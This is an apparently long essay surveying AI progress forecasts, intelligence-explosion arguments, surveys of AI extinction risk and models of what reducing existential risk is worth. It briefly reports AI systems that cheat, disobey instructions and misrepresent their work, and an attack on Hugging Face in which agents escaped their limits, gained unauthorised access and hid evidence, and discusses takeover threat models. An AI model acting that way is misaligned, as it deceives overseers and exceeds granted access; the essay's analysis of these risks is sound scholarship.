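In late 2026, AI does much of the work inside the companies that build it. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI carried out 1% of Anthropic's research and development with people supervising only at a high level, and by August that share had reached 26%. Anthropic reported both figures itself, and neither shows that its research has sped up in proportion. The best systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could complete only those that take seconds. They also cheat, disobey instructions and misrepresent their work, and GPT-6 still fails some debugging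 tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can finish.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects relatively fast AI progress. It forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for that date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group's August update shortened its timelines slightly further. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

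Most experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect a longer wait. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, gave a median of 2047. Multiplying the experts' chances for each year by 80% gives an overall chance of AGI of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

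The fast and slow forecasts conflict less than the dates suggest. Software that replaces programmers could arrive decades before a system that beats top professionals in every office job, and superintelligence is a higher standard still. Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts, researchers gave a median date of 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for when every *occupation* could be automated.

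One early result favours the faster forecasts. The panel also predicted the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

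### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

Many of the forecasts with the earliest arrival dates depend on AI speeding up its own development. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than us at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could build an improved version of itself, which could build a better one, and so on.

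Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. These companies now employ thousands. Better software would then reduce the computing power each automated researcher needs, so the company could run even more of them.

Whether this process speeds up or dies away depends on a quantity called the returns to research effort, *r*. It measures how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. In the simplest model, the automated workforce grows in step with efficiency, and each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before:

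- If *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer, and progress slows down.
- If *r* = 1, every doubling takes the same time.
- If *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time.
- If *r* = 1.9, each doubling takes 28% less time.

The last two values are the lowest and highest central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks.

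Other obstacles may well hinder an explosion. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether experiments have to grow that way. A training run can take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. Some tasks may also be hard to automate and delay everything else.

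In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad doubts that self-improving AI would quickly become far more intelligent than humans. He argues that good ideas become harder to find. For example, economists have found that keeping up the growth in chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He adds that a process can go only as fast as its slowest part, and that physical limits eventually stop hardware from improving. He also notes that in fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has often produced only roughly linear gains in performance.

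The estimates of *r* partly answer Thorstad's point about ideas, because they already include the growing difficulty of research. If *r* is above 1, the larger workforce more than makes up for that difficulty. His point about performance is harder to answer, because measures of efficiency show how many fewer resources a given result requires, not how much more intelligent a system becomes with ten times the resources. But steady gains in chess were enough for programs to surpass every human player. Thorstad's argument is stronger against a sudden leap than against AI that eventually surpasses us.

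Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. The company researchers see more of the relevant evidence, but they also have more reason to believe in their own product. Despite this disagreement, 20 of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

### Estimates of the risk

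Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gave unaligned AI a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, more than all other dangers combined. He has explained this as a 50% chance that people build AI that surpasses humanity and a 20% chance that we then lose control of our future. He warned that the true figure could easily be three times higher or lower.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tested whether argument could bring people's estimates closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), which ran it, reports that the participants included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. They spent four months making forecasts and debating in teams, with incentives to persuade one another. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. For extinction caused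 by AI, the medians were about 3% and 0.4%. According to Longterm Wiki, few participants changed their views.

It isn't obvious which group to trust. People who already fear AI are more likely to become experts on its dangers, which would raise the experts' estimates. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within a year or two, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinction. In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts and found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more.

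AI Impacts surveys a much larger group, researchers who have published at leading AI venues. It asks them for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this question in 2023, with a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received replies from about 10% and analysed 1,580 of them. The median answer had risen to 10%.

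| Who and when | What they estimated | Median | Further figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century | 10% (one person's estimate) | Could be three times higher or lower |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100, any cause | 6% | 20% for a catastrophe |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 1% | 9% for a catastrophe |
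| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | 5% | Mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | The same | 10% | Mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% | 1% by 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026, rapid progress | The same | 10% | 5% by 2050 |

The means in the AI Impacts surveys are far above the medians because a minority of respondents is very worried. Across three versions of the question in the latest survey, 51% of respondents put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. The mean is arguably the better summary for an expected-value calculation, since it gives weight to both people who expect disaster and people who dismiss it.

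These figures have several weaknesses. The answers date from December 2024, before most of the progress in automated research. AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few researchers from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less. The question also covers any permanent loss of human power, including a takeover by successors whose lives are full of value, which Bostrom would not call an existential catastrophe. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk first when asked an open question about their concerns, though researchers can take a risk seriously without it being their main concern.

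The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures, from May and June 2026, come from a panel that had 339 experts when it began in 2025. The median expert expects the risk by 2100 to be five times higher if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 than if it remains a capable assistant. If progress is that rapid, experts attribute about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI.

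But the panel's question is about deaths, so it leaves out a bloodless takeover and includes disasters from which humanity would recover. The 10% could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of existential risk. We also can't simply average the slow and rapid figures. The institute asked its experts what share of the panel would *say* in 2030 that progress had been rapid, and their average answer was 23%. After critics objected, it stopped presenting this number as the probability of rapid progress.

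Several prominent researchers now give figures for a much shorter period. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton says a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is not unreasonable, but adds that nobody knows how to estimate it. His figure is far more pessimistic than a 10% chance by 2100.

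### What separates the extremes

Yudkowsky and Soares think all these numbers are too low. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly cause human extinction. They compare training to evolution, which favoured human ancestors who ate energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners. Similarly, training for helpful behaviour might produce a system whose goals are only loosely connected with helping. Developers can correct such failures in weak systems, but with a system strong enough to take over, they have to succeed at the first attempt.

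Critics can accept that training is unreliable and still doubt that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Unlike evolution, AI training is overseen by developers, who can to some extent inspect a system and retrain it if it goes wrong. If capabilities grow gradually, developers can also use each generation of AI to study the next. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that weaker systems have never had a real opportunity to take over the world, so their good behaviour shows little about what a stronger one would do if it had the chance.

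At the other extreme, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, much as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until they were rebuilt around them, and hospitals, banks and governments will need time to reorganise around AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, because a brilliant system can do little damage if nobody gives it access to anything important. Organisations have good commercial reasons to demand reliability before granting that access. If they are right, audits, monitoring and limited permissions can keep AI under control without a permanent solution to alignment.

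To pessimists, the attack on Hugging Face shows capable systems escaping their limits and hiding the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor could treat it as an ordinary security failure that better isolation would have prevented. But the attack weakens one of their assumptions, because the agents obtained access that nobody had chosen to give them.

Other evidence could distinguish the two views more clearly. If AI does most of the research at the leading companies and progress still barely accelerates, the case for an explosion becomes much weaker. Chan and colleagues think that recent productivity gains are approaching the level needed to start an explosion but have not reached it. To check this, governments would need figures that only the companies have, such as how much of their research budgets goes to people, experiments and AI labour.

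The claim that extinction is nearly certain would also be harder to defend if more capable systems proved easier to understand and correct. So far, however, Chan and colleagues report that recent generations have become harder to oversee. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to wait for proof of reliability before letting AI make important decisions, so widespread delegation without such proof would be evidence against their view.

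Such evidence may still change people's minds very little. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger looked for events before 2030 that would shift their views. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. The participants expected the answer to one of their best questions about such events to narrow that gap by about one percentage point.

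## What a reduction in risk this century is worth

Suppose the risk of extinction this century is 20% and somebody finds a way to cut it to 18%. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by two percentage points. To work out what that increase is worth, we need to know how much value to expect from survival. Estimates of 10¹⁶ or 10⁵⁸ possible lives aren't enough on their own, because humanity may survive this century and still die out in the next.

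### The Simple Model

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits the standard model of this problem to Toby Ord and to Thomas Adamczewski, who had worked out an unpublished draft of Ord's in more detail. The model rests on three assumptions:

- Every century of human life has the same value, *v*.
- Every century carries the same risk of existential catastrophe, *r*.
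- Every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it.

(Both letters had other meanings in the discussion of AI research and AI successors.)

A century counts only if humanity gets through it. The present century is therefore worth (1 − *r*)*v* in expectation, the next one (1 − *r*)²*v*, and so on. The whole future adds up to

*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

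This formula produced the figures of four and nearly 1,000 centuries quoted after the toy calculation.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave all later risks as they were. The value of the cut follows in three steps:

1. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*.
2. Surviving it brings this century and everything after it, which is worth *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*.
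3. The cut is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The value of cutting the risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk was. Halving it is worth half a century whether it starts at 20% or 2%. Halving the 20% risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points instead of one, but the future it saves is only a tenth as long.

The formula also implies that removing all of this century's risk would gain only *v*, the value of one century. Humanity would be certain to reach the year 2100, but it would then face the same odds that it faces today, so the gain would be one extra century.

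Small reductions in risk seem to have very modest value under this ceiling. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers an action that reduces the risk by a trillionth of its present size. The action is worth a trillionth of a century, or a hundredth of one life if a century holds ten billion lives, so lifting several people out of poverty might well do more good.

A constant risk has the same effect as the discount rates economists apply to future benefits. A 20% risk per century is equivalent to a discount rate of about 0.2% a year. Economists often use rates of several percent, but even this much lower rate makes an endless future worth only as much as four centuries. Thorstad suggests that critics of longtermism could therefore give the far future little weight without claiming that people matter less because they live later.

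Work on existential risk still has value under this ceiling. Greaves and MacAskill guess that a billion dollars spent on AI safety cuts the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point. In the Simple Model with a 20% risk, surviving this century is worth five centuries, or 50 billion lives. A billion dollars then saves 500,000 lives in expectation, at $2,000 each, which is half the price of saving a life with malaria nets. But this advantage would disappear if a billion dollars cut the risk by only half as much as they guess.

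### Changing the assumptions

Measuring cuts in percentage points, rather than as a fraction of the risk, weakens the case for reducing risk for anyone who thinks the risk is high. One might prefer this measure because cutting a risk from 20% to 10% is probably much harder than cutting it from 2% to 1%. If *f* now stands for the cut in percentage points, its value is *fv*/*r*, so one point is worth half a century when the risk is 2% and a twentieth of a century when it is 20%. The maximum value of a cut stays the same, since nobody can remove more risk than there is.

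A more promising change is to let the value of a century grow over time, since future centuries may hold more people, and those people may live longer and better lives. *High risk, low reward* works through several growth rates. If value grows linearly, the *n*th century from now is worth *nv*, and cutting this century's risk by the fraction *f* is worth *fv*/*r*. If it grows quadratically, the *n*th century is worth *n*²*v*, and the cut is worth *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*². We might expect cubic growth if settlers spread through space in every direction at a constant speed. The table gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk.

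| How value grows | Risk of 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linearly | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* | 500*v* |
| Quadratically | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* | 5 million *v* |
| Cubically | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | 75 million *v* | 75 billion *v* |

Growth adds most to the value of reducing risk when the risk is already low. At 20% per century, humanity has about a 1% chance of lasting twenty centuries, so it is very unlikely to reach the distant, richer centuries. Thorstad's central claim is that, in these models, high risk counts against working on existential risk, though many people who call for that work believe the risk is high and treat this as support for it.

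If value grew by a fixed percentage each century, the expected value of the future would be infinite whenever growth was fast enough to offset the risk. At a 20% risk per century, growth of 25% per century, or about 0.2% a year, would be enough. Thorstad replies that no such growth can last. If income per person rose by 2.1% a year indefinitely, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

Physical limits rule out endless growth, but they allow a fast start, and an early jump in value changes the result far more than the shape of the curve. Thorstad doesn't work out this case, but it takes one line. Suppose that the risk stays at 20% forever, and that from the next century onwards each century is worth a billion times as much as the present one. A 10% cut in today's risk is then worth

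0.1 × 0.8 × 1,000,000,000*v* = 80 million *v*.

If the jump comes after ten centuries, the figure is still about 11 million *v*. If it comes after a hundred, the figure is 0.02*v* plus the tenth of a century's value that the cut has even without the jump. *High risk, low reward* acknowledges that the timing matters, and that expansion into space would have to begin soon to make much difference. Superintelligence could make that expansion decades away rather than millennia (see *How large the future could be*). Someone who expects this can reject the ceiling without assuming that the world will ever become safe.

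The Simple Model also assumes that we can affect the risk only in our own century, but people might found institutions that protect their descendants too. Removing all risk for the next *N* centuries is worth *N* centuries, since the original risk returns once the protection ends. An institution would have to last for an extremely long time for that value to be astronomical.

Suppose, then, that people could cut the risk by a fraction *f* in every century at once. The gain is

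*f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*.

The gain in this formula grows without limit as *f* approaches 100%, but it grows slowly at first. With a 20% risk, a 10% cut in every century is worth only five-ninths of a century, and a 90% cut is worth 45 centuries. Even after that 90% cut, humanity would face a 2% risk each century and could expect to last about 50 centuries. To make the gain enormous, people would have to eliminate nearly all the risk and keep it from coming back.

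### A short time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought this might happen by itself. He imagined that many civilisations invent technology powerful enough to destroy them, and that those that learn to limit its use pass safely through a "time of perils". In Thorstad's version of the hypothesis, the risk is *r* for the next *N* centuries and then falls permanently to a much lower post-peril risk, *r*ₗ.

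Let V_SAFE be the value of a future at the lower risk. By the Simple Model's formula, V_SAFE = *v*(1 − *r*ₗ)/*r*ₗ. If people cut this century's risk by the fraction *f*, the gain is

*f*·*v*·[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *r*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1)·*f*·V_SAFE.

The part before the plus sign is what humanity gains during the perilous centuries, which can never exceed *v*. The rest is the added chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future, V_SAFE. For that product to be large, the peril must be short, because the chance of getting through it shrinks by the same proportion with each extra century. The later risk must also be very low, because nothing else in the model makes V_SAFE large.

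The next table again gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, with *r* at 20%. *High risk, low reward* gives the values where the perils last two centuries or more and the later risk is at least 0.01%. The other cells extend its table with the same formula.

| Risk per century after the peril | 1 perilous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
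| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |
| One in a million | 20,000*v* | 16,000*v* | 8,200*v* | 2,700*v* | 290*v* | 0.5*v* |

(The prose of Thorstad's paper gives 160 centuries for a peril of two centuries followed by a 0.1% risk, but his table and formula both give 16.)

If the period of high risk lasts 50 centuries, even a fall in risk to one in a million afterwards hardly matters, because humanity is very unlikely to survive that long. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Each can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The first should put a lot of effort into surviving the weekend, which she has a 64% chance of doing anyway. The second will almost certainly die whatever he does, so he would do better to enjoy the time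 he has.

### One dangerous century

Many people who worry about superintelligence expect something like the weekend. They think humanity will build it once, within the next few decades, and that the outcome will either destroy us or leave us secure. This is the case of a single perilous century, and the long formula then shrinks to

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r*ₗ.

Thorstad's table doesn't include this case, so the figures in the column for it are arithmetic, not a published result. If the present risk is 20% and the later risk is 0.1%, removing a tenth of the present risk is worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20 centuries. If the later risk is one in a million, it is worth 20,000 centuries. The opening toy calculation is also an example of this case, with a later risk of about 0.1%.

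Ord's estimate of natural risk gives a sense of how low these later risks are. He puts the chance that natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in 10,000. If all human-made dangers disappeared after this century and only the natural ones remained, removing a tenth of today's risk would be worth 200 centuries. For it to be worth 20,000 centuries, the survivors would also have to protect themselves against nature a hundred times better than we can.

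If only one century is dangerous, the value of cutting its risk by a given proportion rises in line with the risk, *r*. Removing a tenth of a 20% risk is then worth ten times as much as removing a tenth of a 2% risk. If the danger lasts *N* centuries, the value is proportional to *r*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1), which is greatest when *r* = 1/*N*. Over five dangerous centuries, for example, the same proportional cut becomes more valuable as the risk rises to 20%, and less valuable beyond that. Thorstad's claim that pessimism weakens the case for reducing risk therefore holds if the world stays dangerous for many centuries, but not if the danger is brief.

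A higher estimate of present risk never makes a one-percentage-point reduction more valuable. If only this century is perilous, the reduction is worth 0.01*v*/*r*ₗ whatever the present risk is. If the peril lasts longer, a higher risk makes the reduction worth less. Pessimists can still argue that a large risk is easier to reduce by a whole point, perhaps because nobody has yet taken the obvious precautions.

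### Corrections to published estimates

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this reasoning to other people's published estimates. He works within a broadly total view and doesn't question the use of expected value, but he disputes the numbers. He argues that the estimates confuse the risk over all time with the risk in one century, ignore other dangers, and assume that the population will grow to fill the space available.

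The confusion over time affects a well-known claim in Bostrom's 2013 paper. Bostrom argued that if Earth can support 10¹⁶ future lives, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million of them, because 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸. But those 10¹⁶ lives are spread over a billion years, so humanity would have to survive ten million centuries in a row for all of them to be lived.

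A risk of *r* per century gives a cumulative risk of 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n* over *n* centuries. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving all ten million centuries, the risk in each must be no more than about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad gives 1.6, which is a small error.) That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15% to 20% that many longtermists estimate for this century. The seemingly tiny cut in risk therefore requires an enormous reduction, which people not yet born would have to sustain.

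Suppose instead that Bostrom's reduction applies only to this century's risk, and that the risk in each later century stays at 20%. With his figure of a billion lives per century, surviving this century is worth five billion lives. Reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 50 lives, down from his estimate by a factor of two million.

Thorstad describes keeping the risk low for so long as a coordination problem between generations. Each generation would have to make sacrifices mainly for the benefit of later ones, and could do little to punish successors who refused to do the same. A few careless generations could also undo the work of many careful ones. If the aim is an average risk of one in a million per century, and one generation runs a risk of one in ten, about 100,000 generations would have to run no risk to make up for it.

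Ignoring other dangers has a similar effect. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its present level. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise be alive on Earth at any time for a million years, a total of 10¹⁶ years of life. The spending looked cost-effective by the standards governments use under all three of their models of how likely such a catastrophe is.

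But people saved from a pandemic can still die in a nuclear war or an AI takeover. Thorstad recalculates the estimates with a total existential risk of 20% per century, both for a programme that reduces biological risk in every century and for one that reduces it only in this century. The table shows the cost per year of life at the highest risk in each of the three models.

| Chance of a biological catastrophe per century | Original estimate | Other risks included, cut in every century | Other risks included, cut in this century only |
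|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.125 | $50 | $250 |
| 0.014% | $18 | $7,100 | $35,000 |
| 0.008% | $31 | $12,500 | about $60,000 |

Including the other dangers multiplies each estimated cost per year of life by 400, and limiting the risk reduction to this century multiplies it by another five. Thorstad's benchmark is about $100 per year of life, for the best global health charities. The original estimates were all cheaper than that, but none is after both corrections. This result depends heavily on the assumed total risk of 20% per century. If the total risk is 1% per century, the model with the highest biological risk gives a cost of $13 per year of life for a programme that works only in this century.

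These two corrections depend on whether there is a time of perils, a question Thorstad mostly leaves aside in this paper. If this is the only dangerous century and the risk afterwards is one in 10,000 per century, humanity lasts 10,000 more centuries on average. That is the million years Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed, and the price returns to 12.5 cents. Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives also returns if the later risk is one in ten million per century. Their multiplication is correct if humanity becomes safe soon, so "mistake" is a harsh word for it. But readers who see only the final figure cannot tell that it depends on that assumption.

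### How many people there will be

The remaining correction does not depend on the time of perils. Even a safe world could have few people in it if birth rates stay low.

Women had more than five children on average in 1965 and have about 2.3 now. In many countries the average is well below two, so each generation is smaller than the last. Most demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then fall. Thorstad draws on work by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, who projected the trend further. If the average settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. At 1.8 children, the total is about 30 billion. William MacAskill's scenario, in which ten billion people live on Earth for another 500 million years, implies 5 × 10¹⁶ lives, around two million times as many.

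A future of 20 to 30 billion lives would put even the case for AI safety in doubt, since Greaves and MacAskill's comparison with malaria nets requires at least 25 billion. Other priorities would become more important by comparison. If the population is going to dwindle, persuading people to have more children could add more lives than preventing extinction. A large war or famine might also prevent up to a tenth or a hundredth as many future lives as extinction would.

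Demographers can't know what families will want in a thousand years. Some people expect the trend to reverse, because groups that have many children make up a growing share of the population and machines could take over much of the work of raising a family. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling quickly even in the groups where they are highest, and that children often don't share their parents' wish for a large family. Washing machines, disposable nappies and shorter working hours didn't stop the decline either. These are reasons to doubt a quick recovery, but the total would stay near 30 billion only if birth rates remained below replacement until almost nobody was left.

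Thorstad also tests a much more hopeful forecast. Tarsney compared two ways to spend a million dollars. One produces 10,000 years of healthy life for certain. The other slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, after which people settle space at a tenth of the speed of light. Tarsney's model favours the second if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century.

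In that model the settlers never stop, but Thorstad thinks they would stay on each new planet until it became crowded, which he estimates would take a thousand years. If the next star is five light years away, settlement advances at half a percent of the speed of light. The later risk then has to be below about 0.15% per century for the second option to do more good. At Tarsney's original threshold, the first option would do 500 times as much good as the second.

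Both arguments are about people with bodies and families. A civilisation of digital minds could copy itself as fast as it could build computers, and its members would not need to wait for a planet to fill up. Thorstad leaves digital minds out of his population figures, but he says that if they were programmed to value expansion, they would be far more likely than humans to fill the available space. Superintelligence therefore weakens his objection about population more than it weakens the other two. If nearly all future lives are digital, the total view also has the awkward implication that the safety of digital minds could matter more than the safety of the people now alive.

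### A small chance of lasting safety

Nobody has to be sure of the time of perils to base a decision on it. Suppose you give only a 1% chance to the most favourable case in the table, one dangerous century followed by a risk of one in a million. In the other 99% of cases, you expect the risk to stay at 20% forever. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth

0.01 × 20,000*v* + 0.99 × 0.1*v* ≈ 200*v*.

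Almost all of that comes from the case you consider unlikely. Even at a chance of one in 200,000, it contributes as much as everything else together. If the safe future also holds many more people than the present, the chance can be smaller still. On this reply, Thorstad's models describe what happens if we are certain that the danger will last, and nobody should be certain of that. (*Whether unlived lives and small probabilities should count* discusses whether we should let such small chances guide us.)

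Uncertainty about the size of a *constant* risk does not make reducing risk this century more valuable. Suppose you think it equally likely that the risk is 20% in every century and that it is 0.01% in every century. Under the Simple Model, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1*v* in either case, so its expected value is also 0.1*v*. You would get 50*v* if you multiplied the averages, because a tenth of your average risk of about 10% is one percentage point, and your future is worth about 5,000 centuries on average. That calculation is wrong because the high risk and the long future belong to different worlds. For the value to be much higher than 0.1*v*, there must be some chance that a single world is dangerous now and safe later.

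Thorstad accepts that even a one in a million chance of the right kind of safety could, on many assumptions, make reducing existential risk astronomically valuable, but he replies that every such discount reduces its advantage over other work. Someone might believe that the best work on the far future does 10¹⁵ times as much good as the best work on present problems. If they give the time of perils a one in 100,000 chance, the advantage falls to 10¹⁰. They may also doubt that the total view is right, that the future will be good or that their work will have any effect. Each doubt reduces the advantage further, so no single objection has to defeat the argument alone.

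Someone who thinks a time of perils is as likely as not should only halve the value of reducing risk. Five doubts of that size would together divide it by 32, which is small compared with an advantage of 10¹⁵. The discounts become serious only if people should consider lasting safety very unlikely, or if the advantage was much smaller to begin with. In the table, the most favourable case is worth 200,000 times as much as the Simple Model's 0.1*v*, so a combined discount of that size would eliminate the advantage.

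Thorstad also warns that reducing today's risk would be worth far less if later safety were less complete. The risk might fall sharply within two centuries but rise again occasionally, when someone invents a new weapon or a reckless government comes to power. Suppose it is normally one in a million, but each later century has a 1% chance of being as dangerous as this one. The average later risk is then 0.2%, and removing a tenth of today's risk is worth 10 centuries instead of 20,000. Someone could therefore be confident that the world will soon become much safer and still have little reason to expect a future long enough for the argument to work.

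He adds that the burden of proof lies with those who predict lasting safety. Few quantities rise for a while, fall almost to zero and then stay there forever, and without a specific reason to expect risk to do so, he would give it less than a one-in-a-million chance. *High risk, low reward* considers growing wisdom, growing wealth and the settlement of space as possible reasons, and finds none of them strong enough. But it sets aside the possibility that AI will end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single power able to manage every other risk.

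## Whether superintelligence would make the survivors safe

For humanity's expected future to be a billion years, existential risk has to fall to about one in ten million per century. A billion years is ten million centuries, and at a constant risk *r* per century, the average number of centuries left is (1 − *r*)/*r*. Even then, the chance of lasting a billion years is about 37%. Ord estimates the risk this century at one in six, which is more than a million times the target. Eliminating all human-made risks would not be enough, because he puts natural risk at one in 10,000 per century, a thousand times the target.

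Safety measures rarely cut a danger by a factor of a million. Superintelligence is the usual answer to the question of what could.

### What an aligned superintelligence could do

Suppose that somebody builds a superintelligence and that it is aligned. It could then reduce the remaining risk in several ways:

- It could stop anyone from building a misaligned rival.
- It could detect engineered diseases early, design vaccines against them and help governments avoid wars.
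- It could settle other star systems, so that no disaster on one planet would reach everyone.
- It could run institutions that never forget their purpose or change their minds.

In the boldest version of this case, a single authority governs the world. *What is lock-in* credits Bostrom with the term "singleton" for a world order that has one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could be an elected world government, an AI system or a dictator. A singleton ends war between great powers because only one power remains. It also prevents one reckless government from undoing the caution of all the others. If the singleton lasts, it also solves Thorstad's coordination problem between generations, because the same authority stays in charge.

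Alignment alone would not guarantee the survivors' safety. In *Charting the precipice*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Bernard (2023) points out that it may always be easier to attack with an engineered virus than to defend against one. An aligned AI would then have to stop people from using such weapons, and the necessary surveillance might be politically unacceptable. He also doubts that even a very capable system could prevent supervolcanoes or gamma-ray bursts, and thinks great-power war may be harder still to prevent.

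### Dangers that people face once

An aligned superintelligence would do little for long-term safety if humanity had to keep risking misalignment. Whether that risk would continue depends on whether it is a state risk or a transition risk.

A state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. While hostile countries keep nuclear weapons, every year brings another chance of war. If that chance is 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one war over a thousand years is 63%. A transition risk comes from passing through a change. A patient who survives an operation that had a 10% chance of killing them doesn't face that 10% again the following year.

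Misalignment may be like the operation, in that the danger is greatest when people first give real power to systems more capable than themselves. If those systems are misaligned, humanity loses control and gets no second attempt. If they are aligned, they can help to align their successors and prevent anyone from building dangerous ones. Someone who reasons this way can put the risk at 50% this century and close to zero in later centuries.

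But a transition can also happen more than once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, discuss models in which the danger comes from developing new technologies, not from having them. They mention Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn, some of which may destroy whoever draws them. If each new generation of AI had a 1% chance of turning out misaligned and taking over, a hundred generations would bring the total risk to 63% again. For misalignment to be a one-time danger, either the methods that align the first superintelligence must work for every later one, or somebody must be able to stop new ones from being developed.

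### How an institution could last for millions of years

No government has survived for even ten thousand years, so anyone who expects one to last for millions has to explain how. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI would make it technically feasible. By lock-in they mean that some important feature of the long-term future is uncertain before a certain time, and that far fewer possibilities remain likely afterwards. (Extinction is one example.) Their account has five steps:

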